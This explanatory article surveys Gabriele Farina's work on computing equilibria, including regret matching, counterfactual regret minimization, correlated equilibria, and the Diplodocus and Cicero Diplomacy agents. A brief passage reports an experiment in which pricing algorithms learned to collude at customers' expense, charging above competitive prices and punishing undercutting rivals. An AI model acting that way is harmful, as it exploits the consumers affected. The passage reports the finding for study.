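# Gabriele Farina's research on computing equilibria and mechanisms, and its bearing on cooperative AI

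## Farina's career and the basic ideas of games, equilibrium and regret

Gabriele Farina is an assistant professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who designs algorithms for games. In game theory, a game is any situation in which several parties make choices and what each one gets depends on what the others do. Auctions and poker are both examples. Farina works mainly on games with imperfect information, in which some players know things that others don't. His algorithms search for equilibria, which are combinations of strategies where no player can do better by changing only their own strategy.

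An equilibrium can be bad for everyone involved. For example, two countries in an arms race may each be responding sensibly to the other while both grow poorer. Cooperative AI is the field of research on how AI systems and people can achieve joint gains when their interests differ. Farina's work matters to this field to the extent that his algorithms help self-interested agents, human or artificial, reach outcomes that are good for all of them. His *Curriculum Vitae* (2023) lists three papers at the Cooperative AI workshop of NeurIPS 2020, one of the main machine-learning conferences.

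### From Milan to MIT

Farina grew up in a winemaking area of northern Italy. In *Games people — and machines — play*, a May 2026 profile by MIT News, he recalls writing a program at 16 to solve a board game he played with his younger sister. He used it to prove to her that she had lost long before either of them could see it. He studied automation and control engineering at Politecnico di Milano from 2013 to 2016, where his advisor, Nicola Gatti, introduced him to computational game theory and encouraged him to apply for a doctorate. Farina completed his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University under Tuomas Sandholm in May 2023. From August 2022 he also spent a year as a research scientist at Meta, working on Cicero, an AI agent for the negotiation game Diplomacy. He joined the MIT faculty in September 2023.

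A paper he wrote with Andrea Celli, Alberto Marchesi and Gatti won a best paper award at NeurIPS 2020. His dissertation, on learning and equilibrium computation, won several prizes, including an award from the Association for Computing Machinery's group on economics and computation and an honorable mention for the association's general dissertation award. In 2025 he received a CAREER award, the US National Science Foundation's grant for early-career faculty. He teaches a graduate course on multiagent learning, which he first taught with Constantinos Daskalakis in 2023. The notes are free on MIT OpenCourseWare as *Topics in Multiagent Learning* (2024).

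He is also a 2024 Early Career Fellow of AI2050, a program of the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences. Schmidt Sciences' *Gabriele Farina* lists his project under "Assurance". The project addresses the concern that optimal strategies in imperfect-information games are often randomized, hard to interpret and hard to verify, so people may misapply them and opponents may exploit them. Farina proposes methods that balance interpretability against strategic soundness, with auction design and security games as test cases. The project description covers assurance about computed strategies, but not the separate question of whether an AI system has the right goals.

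In public, Farina talks mostly about what AI can do. He told MIT News that "machines are far better at bluffing than humans", a claim based on poker and, since 2026, the board game Stratego. He also said he was excited to see algorithms for strategic reasoning join "the broader AI revolution". When the Stratego result came out in September 2026, *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego* (Zewe, 2026) listed business negotiation, cybersecurity and military maneuvers as possible uses.

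Farina does not seem to have spoken publicly about AI risk, alignment or regulation as such. The nearest thing to a warning is in the slides for the opening lecture of his MIT course, *Topics in Multiagent Learning* (2024). One of several reasons they give for treating many agents differently from one is that agents trained in isolation can behave badly in combination. The example is an experiment by the economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues with pricing algorithms for two competing firms. Although the algorithms could communicate only through the prices they set, they learned to cooperate, in a sense, at customers' expense, by charging more than the competitive price and punishing a rival that undercut them.

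### The stag hunt

A very small game shows most of the ideas. Anna and Bruno each decide, without seeing the other's choice, whether to hunt stag or hare. Catching a stag takes two people, so each earns 1 if both hunt stag, and a lone stag hunter earns nothing. Hunting hare earns 0.75 whatever the other does. In the table, Anna's payoff comes first.

| | Bruno hunts stag | Bruno hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
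| **Anna hunts stag** | 1, 1 | 0, 0.75 |
| **Anna hunts hare** | 0.75, 0 | 0.75, 0.75 |

If Bruno hunts stag, Anna does best to hunt stag too, since she gets 1 rather than 0.75. If he hunts hare, she should hunt hare. The same holds for Bruno, so the game has two equilibria in which nobody randomizes, one where both hunt stag and one where both hunt hare. These are Nash equilibria, named after the mathematician John Nash, who proved in 1950 that every finite game has at least one if players may randomize.

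Both hunters prefer the stag equilibrium, which gives them 2 in total, compared with 1.5 in the hare equilibrium. Whether they reach it depends on what they expect of each other. If Anna thinks Bruno will play Stag with probability *p*, Stag earns her *p* on average and Hare earns her 0.75, so Stag is the better choice only if *p* is above 3/4. If she is only 70% sure that Bruno will play Stag, she should still hunt hares. At exactly 3/4 she is indifferent, which gives a further equilibrium in which both play Stag with probability 3/4 and earn 0.75 each on average. Neither hunter wants to exploit the other, but caution alone can keep them from the outcome they both prefer.

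### Learning by regret

Real players seldom start at an equilibrium, so researchers study whether players could learn one by playing repeatedly. A player learning alone can steadily improve its results. Farina explains in Nadis (2026), *In game theory, generalists sometimes win out over specialists*, that when others are learning too, a player still has a direction of improvement, but the others' actions keep changing it.

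The usual yardstick for learning under these conditions is regret. It measures how much more a player would have earned by using the best single strategy in every past round, given what the others did. In symbols, as defined by Farina (2024), in *Learning in games*, with uₜ(x) for the payoff of strategy x in round t and xₜ for the strategy the player used:

Regret after T rounds = maxₓ Σₜ uₜ(x) − Σₜ uₜ(xₜ)

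A learner is no-regret if its average regret per round goes to zero as the number of rounds grows, whatever the other players do. Its total regret can still grow, as long as it grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

The obvious rule of always playing the action that would have done best so far fails this test. In the following lecture, Farina gives a sequence of payoffs that defeats it. The second action is worth a half in the opening round, and after that the two actions alternate in being worth 1. The rule picks the wrong action every time and earns nothing, while a player who stuck to either action would have earned about half a point per round.

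Regret matching, which Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell published in 2000, fixes this with a small change. The player tracks a regret for each action, which is the total over all rounds so far of what the action would have earned minus what the player did earn. In the next round, the player chooses each action with probability proportional to its regret, counting negative regrets as zero. If no regret is positive, the player can choose any action.

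Suppose Anna and Bruno both use this rule in the stag hunt and begin by tossing a coin. The game is symmetric, so the same numbers apply to both players.

| Round | Chance of playing Stag | Stag would earn | Hare would earn | Player earns on average | Running regret for Stag | Running regret for Hare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.625 | −0.125 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | −0.875 | 0.125 |
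| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | −1.625 | 0.125 |

After one round only Hare has positive regret, so both players switch to Hare entirely. Each later round makes Stag look worse, because the partner never hunts stag, so they hunt hares forever. Their total regret stays at 0.125, so their average regret falls toward zero, and by the theory's standard both have learned to play perfectly well.

The outcome changes if both players begin by playing Stag with probability 0.8. In the first round, Stag would earn 0.8 and Hare 0.75, while the players earn 0.79. After that round the regret is 0.01 for Stag and −0.04 for Hare, so both play Stag from round two onward. The learning rule is the same in both cases, and the outcome depends on whether the starting probability of Stag is above or below 3/4.

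If payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and the player has A actions, regret matching keeps total regret after T rounds to at most the square root of T × A. With two actions and 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 0.014 per round. The bound holds because the player chooses each action with probability proportional to its positive regret. Weighted by these probabilities, the new regrets average zero, so the vector of new regrets is perpendicular to the positive part of the old regrets. By Pythagoras, the squared length of the positive part can then grow by only a bounded amount per round, so its length grows no faster than the square root of T.

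### Information sets and counterfactual regret

In the stag hunt, each player moves once. Most games Farina studies are extensive-form games, which are represented as a tree of moves and may include chance events, such as a deal of cards, and information hidden from some players. Positions that the player to move cannot tell apart form an information set. For example, a poker player with a pair of queens faces a different position for each hand the opponent might hold, but has to act the same way in all of them.

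The stag hunt can also be drawn as a tree in which Anna chooses first. If Bruno cannot see whether she chose stag or hare, his two positions form one information set, and the game is the same as the one above. If he can see her choice, he has two information sets and can choose stag if she did and hare if she did.

Plain regret matching quickly becomes impractical as game trees grow, because a strategy has to fix an action at every information set. Ten information sets with two actions each already allow 1,024 strategies. Farina notes in his dissertation, *Game-Theoretic Decision Making in Imperfect-Information Games* (2023), that the number of strategies usually grows exponentially with the number of choices. Counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), which Martin Zinkevich and colleagues introduced in 2007, avoids listing them all by running a separate small regret minimizer at each information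 set. The ten information sets then need only twenty running regrets. Each minimizer uses the payoffs that would follow from that point on, weighted by the probability that chance and the other players' choices lead there. The weight leaves out the player's own probability of going there, which is why the method is called "counterfactual". If the regret at every information set grows slowly, so does the player's overall regret.

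In the visible stag hunt, the method starts with both players choosing by coin toss. For Anna, Stag would earn 0.5 and Hare 0.75, so her regrets after round one are −0.125 and 0.125, just as before. Bruno learns separately at each of his two information sets. At "Anna hunted stag", which Anna's coin toss reaches half the time, Stag is worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and Hare 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375, so he will answer Stag with Stag. At "Anna hunted hare", he will answer with Hare. In round two Anna plays Hare, but against Bruno's new strategy Stag would have earned her 1. That adds 0.25 to her regret for Stag, so both her regrets are now 0.125, and in round three she plays each action half the time. Her regrets then move to 0.25 for Stag and zero for Hare, and from round four on both players hunt stag.

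In this example, letting Bruno see Anna's move was enough to bring the same learners to the good equilibrium instead of the bad one. That outcome isn't guaranteed in general, because even when Bruno can see her move, the game has a Nash equilibrium in which he would hunt hare whatever she did and Anna, expecting this, hunts hare too.

### What no-regret play guarantees

In a two-player zero-sum game, one side's gain is the other's loss. If both players have no regret in such a game, their average strategies approach a Nash equilibrium. Farina's notes prove this by adding the two players' average regrets. The players' earnings cancel out because they sum to zero in every round, so the sum of the regrets equals the total amount per round that the players could gain by responding perfectly to each other's average strategies. This total vanishes when the average regrets do. The strategies played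 in individual rounds may keep cycling even as the averages converge. On his MIT page, Farina writes that no other known method of producing strong players scales as well in practice to large games as no-regret learning. For poker and similar games, this theorem is a large part of the reason.

Outside zero-sum games, the players' payoffs do not cancel, and the guarantee is a weaker one that relies on the idea of a correlated equilibrium. Suppose a mediator draws a combination of moves at random, using odds that everyone knows, and privately tells each player which move to make. The odds form a correlated equilibrium if no player gains by disobeying after hearing the advice. In the stag hunt, the mediator could toss a coin and send both players after stag or both after hare. Each would obey and earn 0.875 on average. No pair of independent strategies produces this pattern, because players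 who each sometimes hunted stag and sometimes hare would sometimes choose different animals. The University of Bonn's *Algorithmic Game Theory* (2020) uses the same reasoning to distinguish correlated from Nash equilibria.

A coarse correlated equilibrium is a weaker requirement than a correlated equilibrium. Players must be willing to follow the mediator only when they have to decide before hearing the advice. Suppose a mediator in rock-paper-scissors picks at random among the six combinations in which the two moves differ. A player who ignores the mediator and always plays rock breaks even on average, as does one who follows the advice. But a player who has been told "rock" knows that the opponent has paper or scissors, and would do better with scissors. The mediator's distribution is therefore a coarse correlated equilibrium but not a correlated one. Every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated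 equilibrium, and every correlated equilibrium is also coarse correlated, as the University of Bonn's *Algorithmic Game Theory* (2018) explains.

No-regret players in a general game approach the set of coarse correlated equilibria, with their history of play taking the place of the mediator. Stricter kinds of regret, such as the trigger regret used in Farina's prize-winning NeurIPS paper, lead to stricter equilibria. But the theorem does not determine which equilibrium in the set the players end up near, and some have low payoffs. In the stag hunt, either player can secure 0.75 by hunting hare, so no coarse correlated equilibrium pays anyone less than that. The worst equilibrium is for both to play Hare, and the two learners who began with a coin toss ended up there.

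In that case, a better equilibrium exists, and one can look for ways to find it or to lead learners toward it. The prisoner's dilemma, an early example in Farina's course, has no better equilibrium. Two suspects who both stay silent get one year in jail each, and two who both confess get two years each. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other gets three years. Confessing saves a suspect one year whatever the other does. In a single play of the game, even the set of coarse correlated equilibria therefore contains only the outcome in which both confess. A mediator who can only give advice can't change this, so someone would have to change the payoffs or the rules to get a better outcome.

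## Learning algorithms for large games and correlated play, from 2017

### Faster solving of zero-sum games

CFR solves a game tree by placing a small regret minimizer at every information set. *Regret Circuits* (2018) generalizes this into a method for building regret minimizers from simpler ones. Each regret minimizer receives payoffs and produces strategies, and a designer connects several to cover a strategy set too complicated for any one of them.

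Game trees require only two ways of connecting the boxes. The first is for situations the player must plan for separately, such as holding a king or holding a queen in poker. A separate box can learn each plan, and their regrets add up. The second is for a choice between two branches of the tree. Each branch gets its own box, and an extra box learns how to mix the two. The best fixed strategy within a branch beats that branch's box by at most the box's regret, and the output of either box beats the mixture by at most the mixing box's regret. The regret of the whole circuit is therefore at most the mixing box's regret plus the larger of the two branch regrets. This argument works for any learning algorithm inside the boxes, so researchers can substitute a better one whenever they find it.

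For most of the 2010s, the best box for poker was regret matching+, a variant from 2014 that resets negative running regrets to zero after each round, so that an action with a bad history can come back quickly. Farina, Kroer and Sandholm (2020), in *Faster Game Solving via Predictive Blackwell Approachability*, added a guess about the next round:

zₜ = [zₜ₋₁ + rₜ]⁺

xₜ₊₁ = [zₜ + rₜ]⁺, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1

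Here rₜ lists each action's regret from round t alone, zₜ lists the stored regrets, and [ ]⁺ replaces negative numbers with zero. The player guesses that the next payoffs will equal the last ones, so the latest regrets count twice in choosing the next strategy xₜ₊₁ but only once in the stored regrets.

For example, suppose a player has stored regrets of 3 and 1 and has just mixed two actions equally. The first action would have earned 1 less than the mixture and the second 1 more, so the stored regrets become 2 and 2. Regret matching+ would mix equally again. The predictive rule adds the last round's changes a second time, which gives 1 and 3, so it plays the second action with probability 3/4. Its total regret is at most √2 times the square root of the summed squared errors in the guesses, so accurate guesses keep it small.

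Running this rule at every information set gives predictive CFR+. Farina and colleagues compared it with the fastest earlier CFR variants on 18 benchmark games. It needs almost the same amount of computation per iteration as they do. On Battleship and a pursuit-evasion game, it was ahead by three to six orders of magnitude after 500 iterations and by about ten orders after 2,000. On Goofspiel, a bidding card game, it was ahead by at most one order of magnitude. In an endgame from the match in which the poker program Libratus beat top professionals, predictive CFR+ did about as well as CFR+, and a variant that discounts old regrets was faster than both. The guesses were also much worse in that endgame, with an average error around 10⁻³, compared with 10⁻⁵ in Goofspiel.

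*Regret Matching+* (Farina, Grand-Clément and colleagues, 2023) traced a weakness of the method to its rescaling step. When all the stored regrets are close to zero, a tiny change in them can completely reverse the strategy. For example, a player with regrets of 0.01 and 0 always plays the first action, while one with regrets of 0 and 0.01 always plays the second. These jumps don't hurt the player who makes them, because they happen only when that player's regret is small, but the opponent has to learn against unpredictable play. In a zero-sum game where each player had three actions, one player's strategy kept cycling while the other's regret grew roughly as the square root of the number of rounds T. The average strategies approached equilibrium at a rate of only about 1/√T, although other algorithms guarantee 1/T.

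Farina and colleagues offered two fixes that keep the stored regrets away from zero. One restarts the learner when its regrets fall below a threshold, and the other removes the region around zero from the permitted set. With the second fix, the sum of all players' regrets stays bounded however long they play. The unstable player has no selfish reason to adopt either fix, because the opponent gets the benefit.

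The cut also introduces a parameter to tune and can slow the algorithm in practice. Zhang, Anagnostides and Sandholm removed the need for tuning in *Scale-Invariant Regret Matching and Online Learning with Optimal Convergence* (2025). They treat the length of the regret vector as the inverse of a learning rate, so the learner takes larger steps as the vector shrinks. Their variant shifts the predicted regrets just enough to stop the length from falling. It reaches the 1/T rate and matches or beats predictive regret matching+ on benchmark games.

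The original predictive CFR+, with players updating in turn, still has no general proof of convergence, even for games given by a simple payoff table. It is nonetheless the equilibrium solver in Obscuro, the first superhuman program for Fog of War chess, in which players see only part of the board. In *On the Convergence of Alternating Regret Matching Algorithms*, Nguyen, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) proved that a very small change, adding only half of the last round's regrets as the prediction, gives alternating play the 1/T guarantee and makes the strategies themselves, not just their averages, converge to a single equilibrium. The halved version also reached a given accuracy sooner than the original on most of 15 benchmark games.

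With Zhiyuan Fan and Christian Kroer, Farina showed in *On the Optimality of Dilated Entropy and Lower Bounds for Online Learning in Extensive-Form Games* (2024) that dilated entropy, which measures how spread out a strategy is across a whole game tree, is a nearly optimal basis for learning algorithms in these games. *Optimistic Mirror Descent Either Converges to Nash...* (Anagnostides, Farina and colleagues, 2022) is about a predictive learning method in two-player games that need not be zero-sum. If both players use it, either they get close to a Nash equilibrium or their history of play forms a coarse correlated equilibrium in which any deviation would make a player strictly worse off. *Meta-Learning in Games* (Harris, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2023) shows that players who face a series of similar games can learn faster by starting each one from what worked before. Farina, Schmucker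 and Sandholm (2021) gave a fast algorithm for bandit feedback, where players see only the payoff of what they actually did, and its expected regret grows as √T.

### Play after a mistake

A Nash equilibrium can prescribe foolish play in positions that it never reaches, because play there does not affect anyone's expected payoff. In the stag hunt where Bruno sees Anna's move, one equilibrium has him hunt hare whatever she does. If Anna hunts stag by mistake, Bruno still hunts hare and gets 0.75 instead of the 1 he would get by hunting stag.

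Trembling-hand refinements rule this out. They require every player to choose every action with at least a tiny probability, and then let that probability shrink to zero. As long as Anna sometimes hunts stag, Bruno loses by answering with hare, so that equilibrium disappears. These refinements are hard to compute because the tiny probabilities lead to numbers that ordinary solvers cannot handle accurately. Farina, Gatti and Sandholm (2018) solved this problem for two-player zero-sum games in *Practical Exact Algorithm for Trembling-Hand Equilibrium Refinements in Games*. Their algorithm picks a small probability, solves the game, and checks whether the form of the solution stays optimal for all smaller probabilities. If not, it tries a smaller one. It quickly solved games with tens of thousands of nodes, while earlier methods had managed only toy examples.

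### Advice that arrives during the game

Unlike in zero-sum games, players in other games may be able to gain together, and a mediator can help them do so by recommending moves. If the game has several moves, the timing of the recommendations matters. In an extensive-form correlated equilibrium (EFCE), which Bernhard von Stengel and Françoise Forges introduced in 2008, the mediator draws a complete plan for every player before the game starts. It reveals each recommended move only when the player reaches that information set, and a player who disobeys gets no more recommendations. The distribution of plans is an EFCE if no player can gain by disobeying at any point. In the coarse version, players must decide whether to follow each recommendation before hearing it. This gives them less information to exploit, so more distributions qualify.

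Von Stengel and Forges illustrate the idea with a student and a professor. The student is good or bad with equal probability, knows which, and sends the professor one of two signals, X or Y. The signals have no built-in meaning and don't directly affect the payoffs. The professor then accepts or rejects the student. In the table, the student's payoff comes first.

| | Professor accepts | Professor rejects |
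|---|---|---|
| **Good student** | 4, 10 | 0, 6 |
| **Bad student** | 6, 0 | 0, 6 |

Without a mediator, a bad student can imitate a good one, so the signals are useless. Accepting a student who is equally likely to be good or bad earns the professor 5 on average, and rejecting earns 6. The professor therefore rejects everyone, so the student gets 0 and the professor gets 6.

A mediator can make both the student and the professor better off. It tosses a coin to choose the good student's signal and tells the professor to accept that signal and reject the other. It tosses a second coin to choose the bad student's signal. A good student always gets in, and a bad student gets in half the time. The bad student can't do better by switching signals, because the recommended signal gives no clue about which one the professor will accept. When the professor hears the accepted signal, the student is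 good with probability 2/3, so accepting earns the professor 6.67 on average, more than rejecting would. Overall, the student earns an average of 3.5 and the professor 6.5.

### Learning to correlate without a mediator

Before 2020, algorithms could compute an EFCE centrally in polynomial time, but in practice they did not scale beyond toy problems. Nobody knew whether independent learners could reach one. In their prize-winning paper *No-Regret Learning Dynamics for Extensive-Form Correlated Equilibrium*, Celli, Farina and colleagues (2020) proved that they can. Each learner needs to know its own payoffs and what the others played, but not the others' payoffs.

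The proof starts from trigger deviations. A trigger is an action *a* at an information set *j*. The player follows the plan unless the plan's action at *j* is *a*, in which case the player switches to a fixed alternative for that decision and all their later ones. For example, a bad student might decide to send Y whenever the plan is to send X.

Trigger regret measures how much the best such alternative would have gained. Write Vₜ(π) for what the player would have earned in round t by following π from *j* onward, given what the others did. Then

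Trigger regret for (j, a) = max over π of Σ [Vₜ(π) − Vₜ(actual plan)]

where the sum covers only the rounds in which the player's plan called for *a* at *j*.

A hypothetical mediator shows why low trigger regret leads to an EFCE. The mediator picks one of the T past rounds at random and tells all players to repeat what they planned in that round. A player who hears "play *a*" at *j* learns that the mediator picked one of the rounds in which the plan called for *a* there. The sum covers exactly those rounds, so the average gain from disobeying is the trigger regret divided by T. If this ratio is at most ε for every player and every trigger, nobody can gain more than ε by disobeying, and the history of play is an EFCE up to an error of ε. The mediator exists only in the analysis, since the players become correlated by reacting to each other.

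It remains to find a learner with low trigger regret. Farina, Celli and colleagues (2021), in *Simple Uncoupled No-Regret Learning Dynamics for Extensive-Form Correlated Equilibrium*, the extended version of the prize paper, build one from a general recipe by Geoffrey Gordon and colleagues. The trick is to let an ordinary regret minimizer choose among deviations instead of strategies. In each round:

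1. The regret minimizer proposes a deviation φ, which may be a mixture of many trigger deviations.
2. The player finds a strategy x that φ leaves unchanged, so that φ(x) = x, and plays it.
3. After seeing what the others did, the player scores every possible deviation by what it would have earned if applied to x.

Suppose a player has a single decision between two actions, and a deviation φ switches from the first to the second with probability 0.3 and from the second to the first with probability 0.1. If the player's strategy x chooses the first action a quarter of the time, φ leaves it unchanged, because 0.25 × 0.3 equals 0.75 × 0.1. Since φ(x) = x, the proposed deviation earns the same as the player's strategy. The regret for not having proposed a better deviation therefore equals the regret for not having used one, which is the trigger regret.

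Both parts of the recipe are manageable in a game tree. For each trigger, a copy of CFR learns the alternative strategy, and one more regret minimizer mixes the triggers, much as in a regret circuit. The player computes the unchanged strategy by working from the top of the tree down. Trigger regret grows as √T with high probability, so the error falls as 1/√T.

The 2020 algorithm differs in detail, using several small learners at each information set, and Celli and colleagues tested it on games with up to three players. The error fell at roughly 1/T, faster than the theoretical guarantee, although Battleship was noticeably harder. The algorithm produces coarse equilibria as a by-product. On a version of Leduc poker, a simplified poker game, with over 9,000 information sets, it came within 0.1 of a coarse equilibrium in about nine hours. Earlier methods had failed to do this in 24 hours with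 1,200 information sets.

### Deviations that trigger regret misses

The bad student can do better than switching signals by finding out what signal the mediator would have recommended to a good student and sending that. The professor always accepts it, which raises the bad student's payoff from 3 to 6 and the student's average payoff over both types from 3.5 to 5. No trigger deviation can do this, because a trigger deviation depends only on the advice for the student's actual type.

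The same gap appears in learning. Pollatos and Marchesi (2026) point out in *Breaking the Square-Root Barrier for Linear Swap Regret in Polyhedral Games* that players who cycle through the mediator's four equally likely combinations of plans have zero trigger regret after each full cycle. Yet the student could have earned 1.5 more per round by always using the signal planned for a good student.

That deviation is linear because it multiplies the strategy, written as a list of probabilities, by a matrix that copies the entries for "good" into the places for "bad". *Polynomial-Time Linear-Swap Regret Minimization in Imperfect-Information Sequential Games* (Farina and Pipis, 2023) gave the first efficient learner with low regret against all linear deviations, known as linear-swap regret. The main step was to describe every matrix that turns valid strategies into valid strategies, using a number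 of linear constraints that grows polynomially with the size of the game. The recipe above then applies, with linear programming used to find the unchanged strategy.

The algorithm runs in polynomial time, but the proven bound on its time per round grows with the tenth power of the number of action sequences a player has. In practice, Farina and Pipis used a laptop to run it on a three-player poker game with 315 sequences, and all their experiments took about 12 hours of computing. Their learner reduced both linear-swap and trigger regret, while the linear-swap regret of a learner designed to minimize trigger regret varied erratically.

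The stronger guarantee leaves both players worse off in the signalling game. If a student of either type can use the other type's signal, both types must have the same probability A of getting in, or one would copy the other. The professor then earns 6 + 4A on average from good students and 6 − 6A from bad ones, or 6 − A overall. Rejecting everyone earns the professor 6, so A must be zero. Learners with no linear-swap regret therefore approach payoffs of 0 and 6, the same as without a mediator. The arrangement worth 3.5 and 6.5 depended on a bad student not considering the better deviation. The stronger guarantee does protect a learner in other settings. Farina and Pipis cite a result by Yishay Mansour and colleagues that, in some games with private information, a learner without it can lose more to an opponent who plans around its learning rule.

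Learning has also become faster. Anagnostides, Farina and Sandholm showed in 2023 that trigger regret can grow as slowly as the logarithm of T when all players use the same kind of algorithm. Pollatos and Marchesi extended this to all linear deviations in November 2026. The difficulty was that a small change in the proposed deviation might cause a large jump in the strategy that the deviation leaves unchanged. They proved that in game trees the jump stays limited if every entry of the deviation's matrix stays positive. Their bound is proportional to n²M⁴ log T for n players with at most M final action sequences each. With two players and M = 100, n²M⁴ is already 400 million, so even with a constant factor of 1 the bound is uninformative before about ten billion rounds. The bound also doesn't cover play against opponents who use a different algorithm, for which the best efficient guarantee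 still grows as √T.

### Expected variational inequalities

The idea of checking a distribution against a limited set of deviations also works outside games. Many problems in economics and engineering are variational inequalities. Given a set X and a function F that assigns a vector to each point, the task is to find a point x in X with

⟨F(x), x′ − x⟩ ≥ 0 for every x′ in X

where ⟨ , ⟩ is the inner product. If x lists all the players' strategies and F(x) gives the directions in which their payoffs fall fastest, the solutions are Nash equilibria. Finding one is intractable in general. Zhang, Anagnostides and colleagues (2025), in *Expected Variational Inequalities*, a paper Farina co-wrote, look instead for a probability distribution μ over X with

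E over x drawn from μ of ⟨F(x), φ(x) − x⟩ ≥ 0 for every deviation φ in a chosen set Φ

If Φ contains every possible function, the problem is no easier than the original. A deviation can then pick the most damaging x′ separately for each x, so the average can be nonnegative only if practically every x that μ produces solves the original problem. A linear deviation must apply one rule to all points, and a limited number of coefficients describes that rule. An algorithm can also efficiently find a fixed point of a linear deviation, where φ(x) − x is zero and the condition therefore holds for that deviation. The algorithm collects such points for one deviation after another until some mixture of them satisfies the condition for all linear deviations at once, up to a small error. This takes polynomial time. In a game, the solutions for linear deviations by one player at a time are the equilibria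 that learners with no linear-swap regret approach.

### Some equilibrium, not a good one

None of these methods is designed to produce a high total payoff, and none guarantees one. Celli and colleagues ran their algorithm from 100 random starts on a small version of Goofspiel and found total payoffs not too far from the best possible. They also warned that a high total may go mostly to the players with the largest payoffs, at the expense of the others. Finding the best equilibrium of this kind is much harder than finding any equilibrium, as Farina and Pipis proved for linear deviations. The hare equilibrium of the simultaneous stag hunt is even trembling-hand perfect, so it meets every equilibrium condition in this section.

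## Diplomacy, language models and Stratego, 2022 to 2026

### Why self-play fails in Diplomacy

When a game has several equilibria, a player has to find the one that the others expect. Driving on the left and driving on the right are both equilibria, for example, but drivers in Italy expect each other to keep right. Two-player zero-sum games don't have this problem, because an equilibrium strategy is safe against any opponent. A program can therefore learn such a game by self-play, or playing against copies of itself.

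In games that involve cooperation, the copies may settle on conventions that people don't share. In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) give the example of a self-driving car at a four-way stop, which has to follow human customs rather than its own solution. More computing power doesn't solve this, because the copies already play well with each other.

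In the board game Diplomacy, seven players each control a European power and compete for 34 supply centers. They all move at once, and a player can rarely advance without support from someone else's units. Players negotiate in private before each turn, but their agreements aren't binding. A player who controls 18 centers takes the whole score. Otherwise, in the experiments below, players share the score in proportion to the square of the number of centers they control. The shares always add up to 100%, so players who cooperate can gain together only at the expense of the rest.

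### Staying close to human play

Jacob and colleagues, with Farina among the lead authors, proposed a rule called piKL. It starts from an imitation model, a neural network that predicts what people do in a given position. Such models usually play worse than the people they copy. piKL therefore assumes that each player wants a high payoff but pays a penalty for straying from human habits:

payoff of π − λ × KL(π, τ)

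Here π is the player's strategy, τ is the imitation model's prediction, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If the other players' behavior is fixed, the best strategy under this penalty is

probability of action a ∝ τ(a) × exp(value of a / λ)

Suppose people in some position support their ally 90% of the time and attack the ally 10% of the time. Supporting is worth 0.2 and attacking 0.4. With λ = 1, the difference in value multiplies the odds of attacking by only e^0.2, or about 1.22, so the probability of an attack rises from 10% to 12%. With λ = 0.05, it multiplies the odds by e^4, or about 55, and the probability rises to 86%. As λ shrinks, play shifts from nearly human to nearly selfish. An action that people never choose keeps a probability of zero at either λ.

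The values depend on what the other players do, so the algorithm repeatedly updates each player's strategy against the others' play so far. This is a form of regret minimization in which the penalty counts as part of the payoff. Jacob and colleagues credit Farina as the main person to formulate this version. In Diplomacy without messages, the algorithm predicted human moves as accurately as pure imitation did and played much better.

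Adding search sometimes made a model both stronger and more human-like. In chess, the best imitation model predicted 53.2% of the moves of players rated around 1900. Adding a search that also penalized departures from human play raised this to 54.3%. With some settings, the search beat the imitation model in more than 90% of games and still predicted human moves better. This is probably because strong players plan ahead, which an imitation model does poorly without search.

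Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues used the rule to build Diplodocus, an agent for Diplomacy without messages (*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, 2022). Farina worked mainly on the theory and on a new variant of piKL that replaces the single λ with a range of values. The range lets Diplodocus account for some players who keep closely to human habits and others who pursue their payoff harder. Diplodocus chooses its own move with a λ at the bottom of the range, which makes the move close to the best reply to fairly human play.

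The team tested four agents in 200 games, 50 each. Every game had one agent and six people, all anonymous. The 62 human participants ranged from beginners to experts and knew that one player in each game was an AI. The organizers paid participants by the hour so nobody had a financial reason to collude. The ranks below use Elo ratings, which adjust for opponents' strength, and cover the 43 participants who played at least five games.

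| Agent | How it was trained | Average score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Self-play with a stronger pull toward human play | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | Self-play with a weaker pull | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | To respond as well as possible to the imitation model | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | Self-play without human data | 13% | 32 |

An equal share would be 14.3%, so DORA did slightly worse than an average player. The standard errors are three to four percentage points, and Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that the results don't prove Diplodocus is better than the best humans or clearly better than BRBot. Diplodocus's lead over DORA is much larger. Three expert players reviewed the games without knowing which agent was which, and each chose one of the two Diplodocus agents as the one they would most like to cooperate with.

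### How Cicero negotiated

Cicero plays the full game, including the negotiations. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, trained its language model on about 12.9 million messages from 40,408 human games. During each negotiation period, Cicero works as follows:

1. It predicts everyone's moves. An imitation model estimates what each player will do, given the board and that player's conversation with Cicero. piKL then shifts the estimates toward moves that would benefit the player.
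2. It plans its own move. Cicero looks for the move with the highest expected value against these predictions, with a small penalty for moves that a human would be unlikely to make after the same conversation.
3. It decides what to propose. Cicero pairs its planned move with a move by the person it is writing to. It considers only moves that this person seems likely to make, and among these it picks the one that is best for Cicero.
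4. It writes a message. The language model, which has 2.7 billion parameters, turns the pair of moves into text, such as a request for support into Bulgaria.
5. It filters the message. Sixteen classifiers look for nonsense, and other checks reject messages that contradict the planned moves or would make Cicero's plan less valuable, for example by warning a player of an attack.

Cicero recalculates its plan whenever it sends or receives a message. At the end of the turn, it plays the latest version.

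In small tests, the filters caught 83% of nonsensical messages and 65% of those that contradicted Cicero's plan. Experts judged 93% of Cicero's unfiltered messages consistent with its plan, compared with 76% of messages from a language model that received neither the plan nor the state of the board.

From August to October 2022, Cicero played 40 games in an online league against 82 people. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its opponents. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game, and second among the 19 who played at least five. It also won an eight-game tournament within the league. The five-minute negotiation periods may have helped hide its mistakes.

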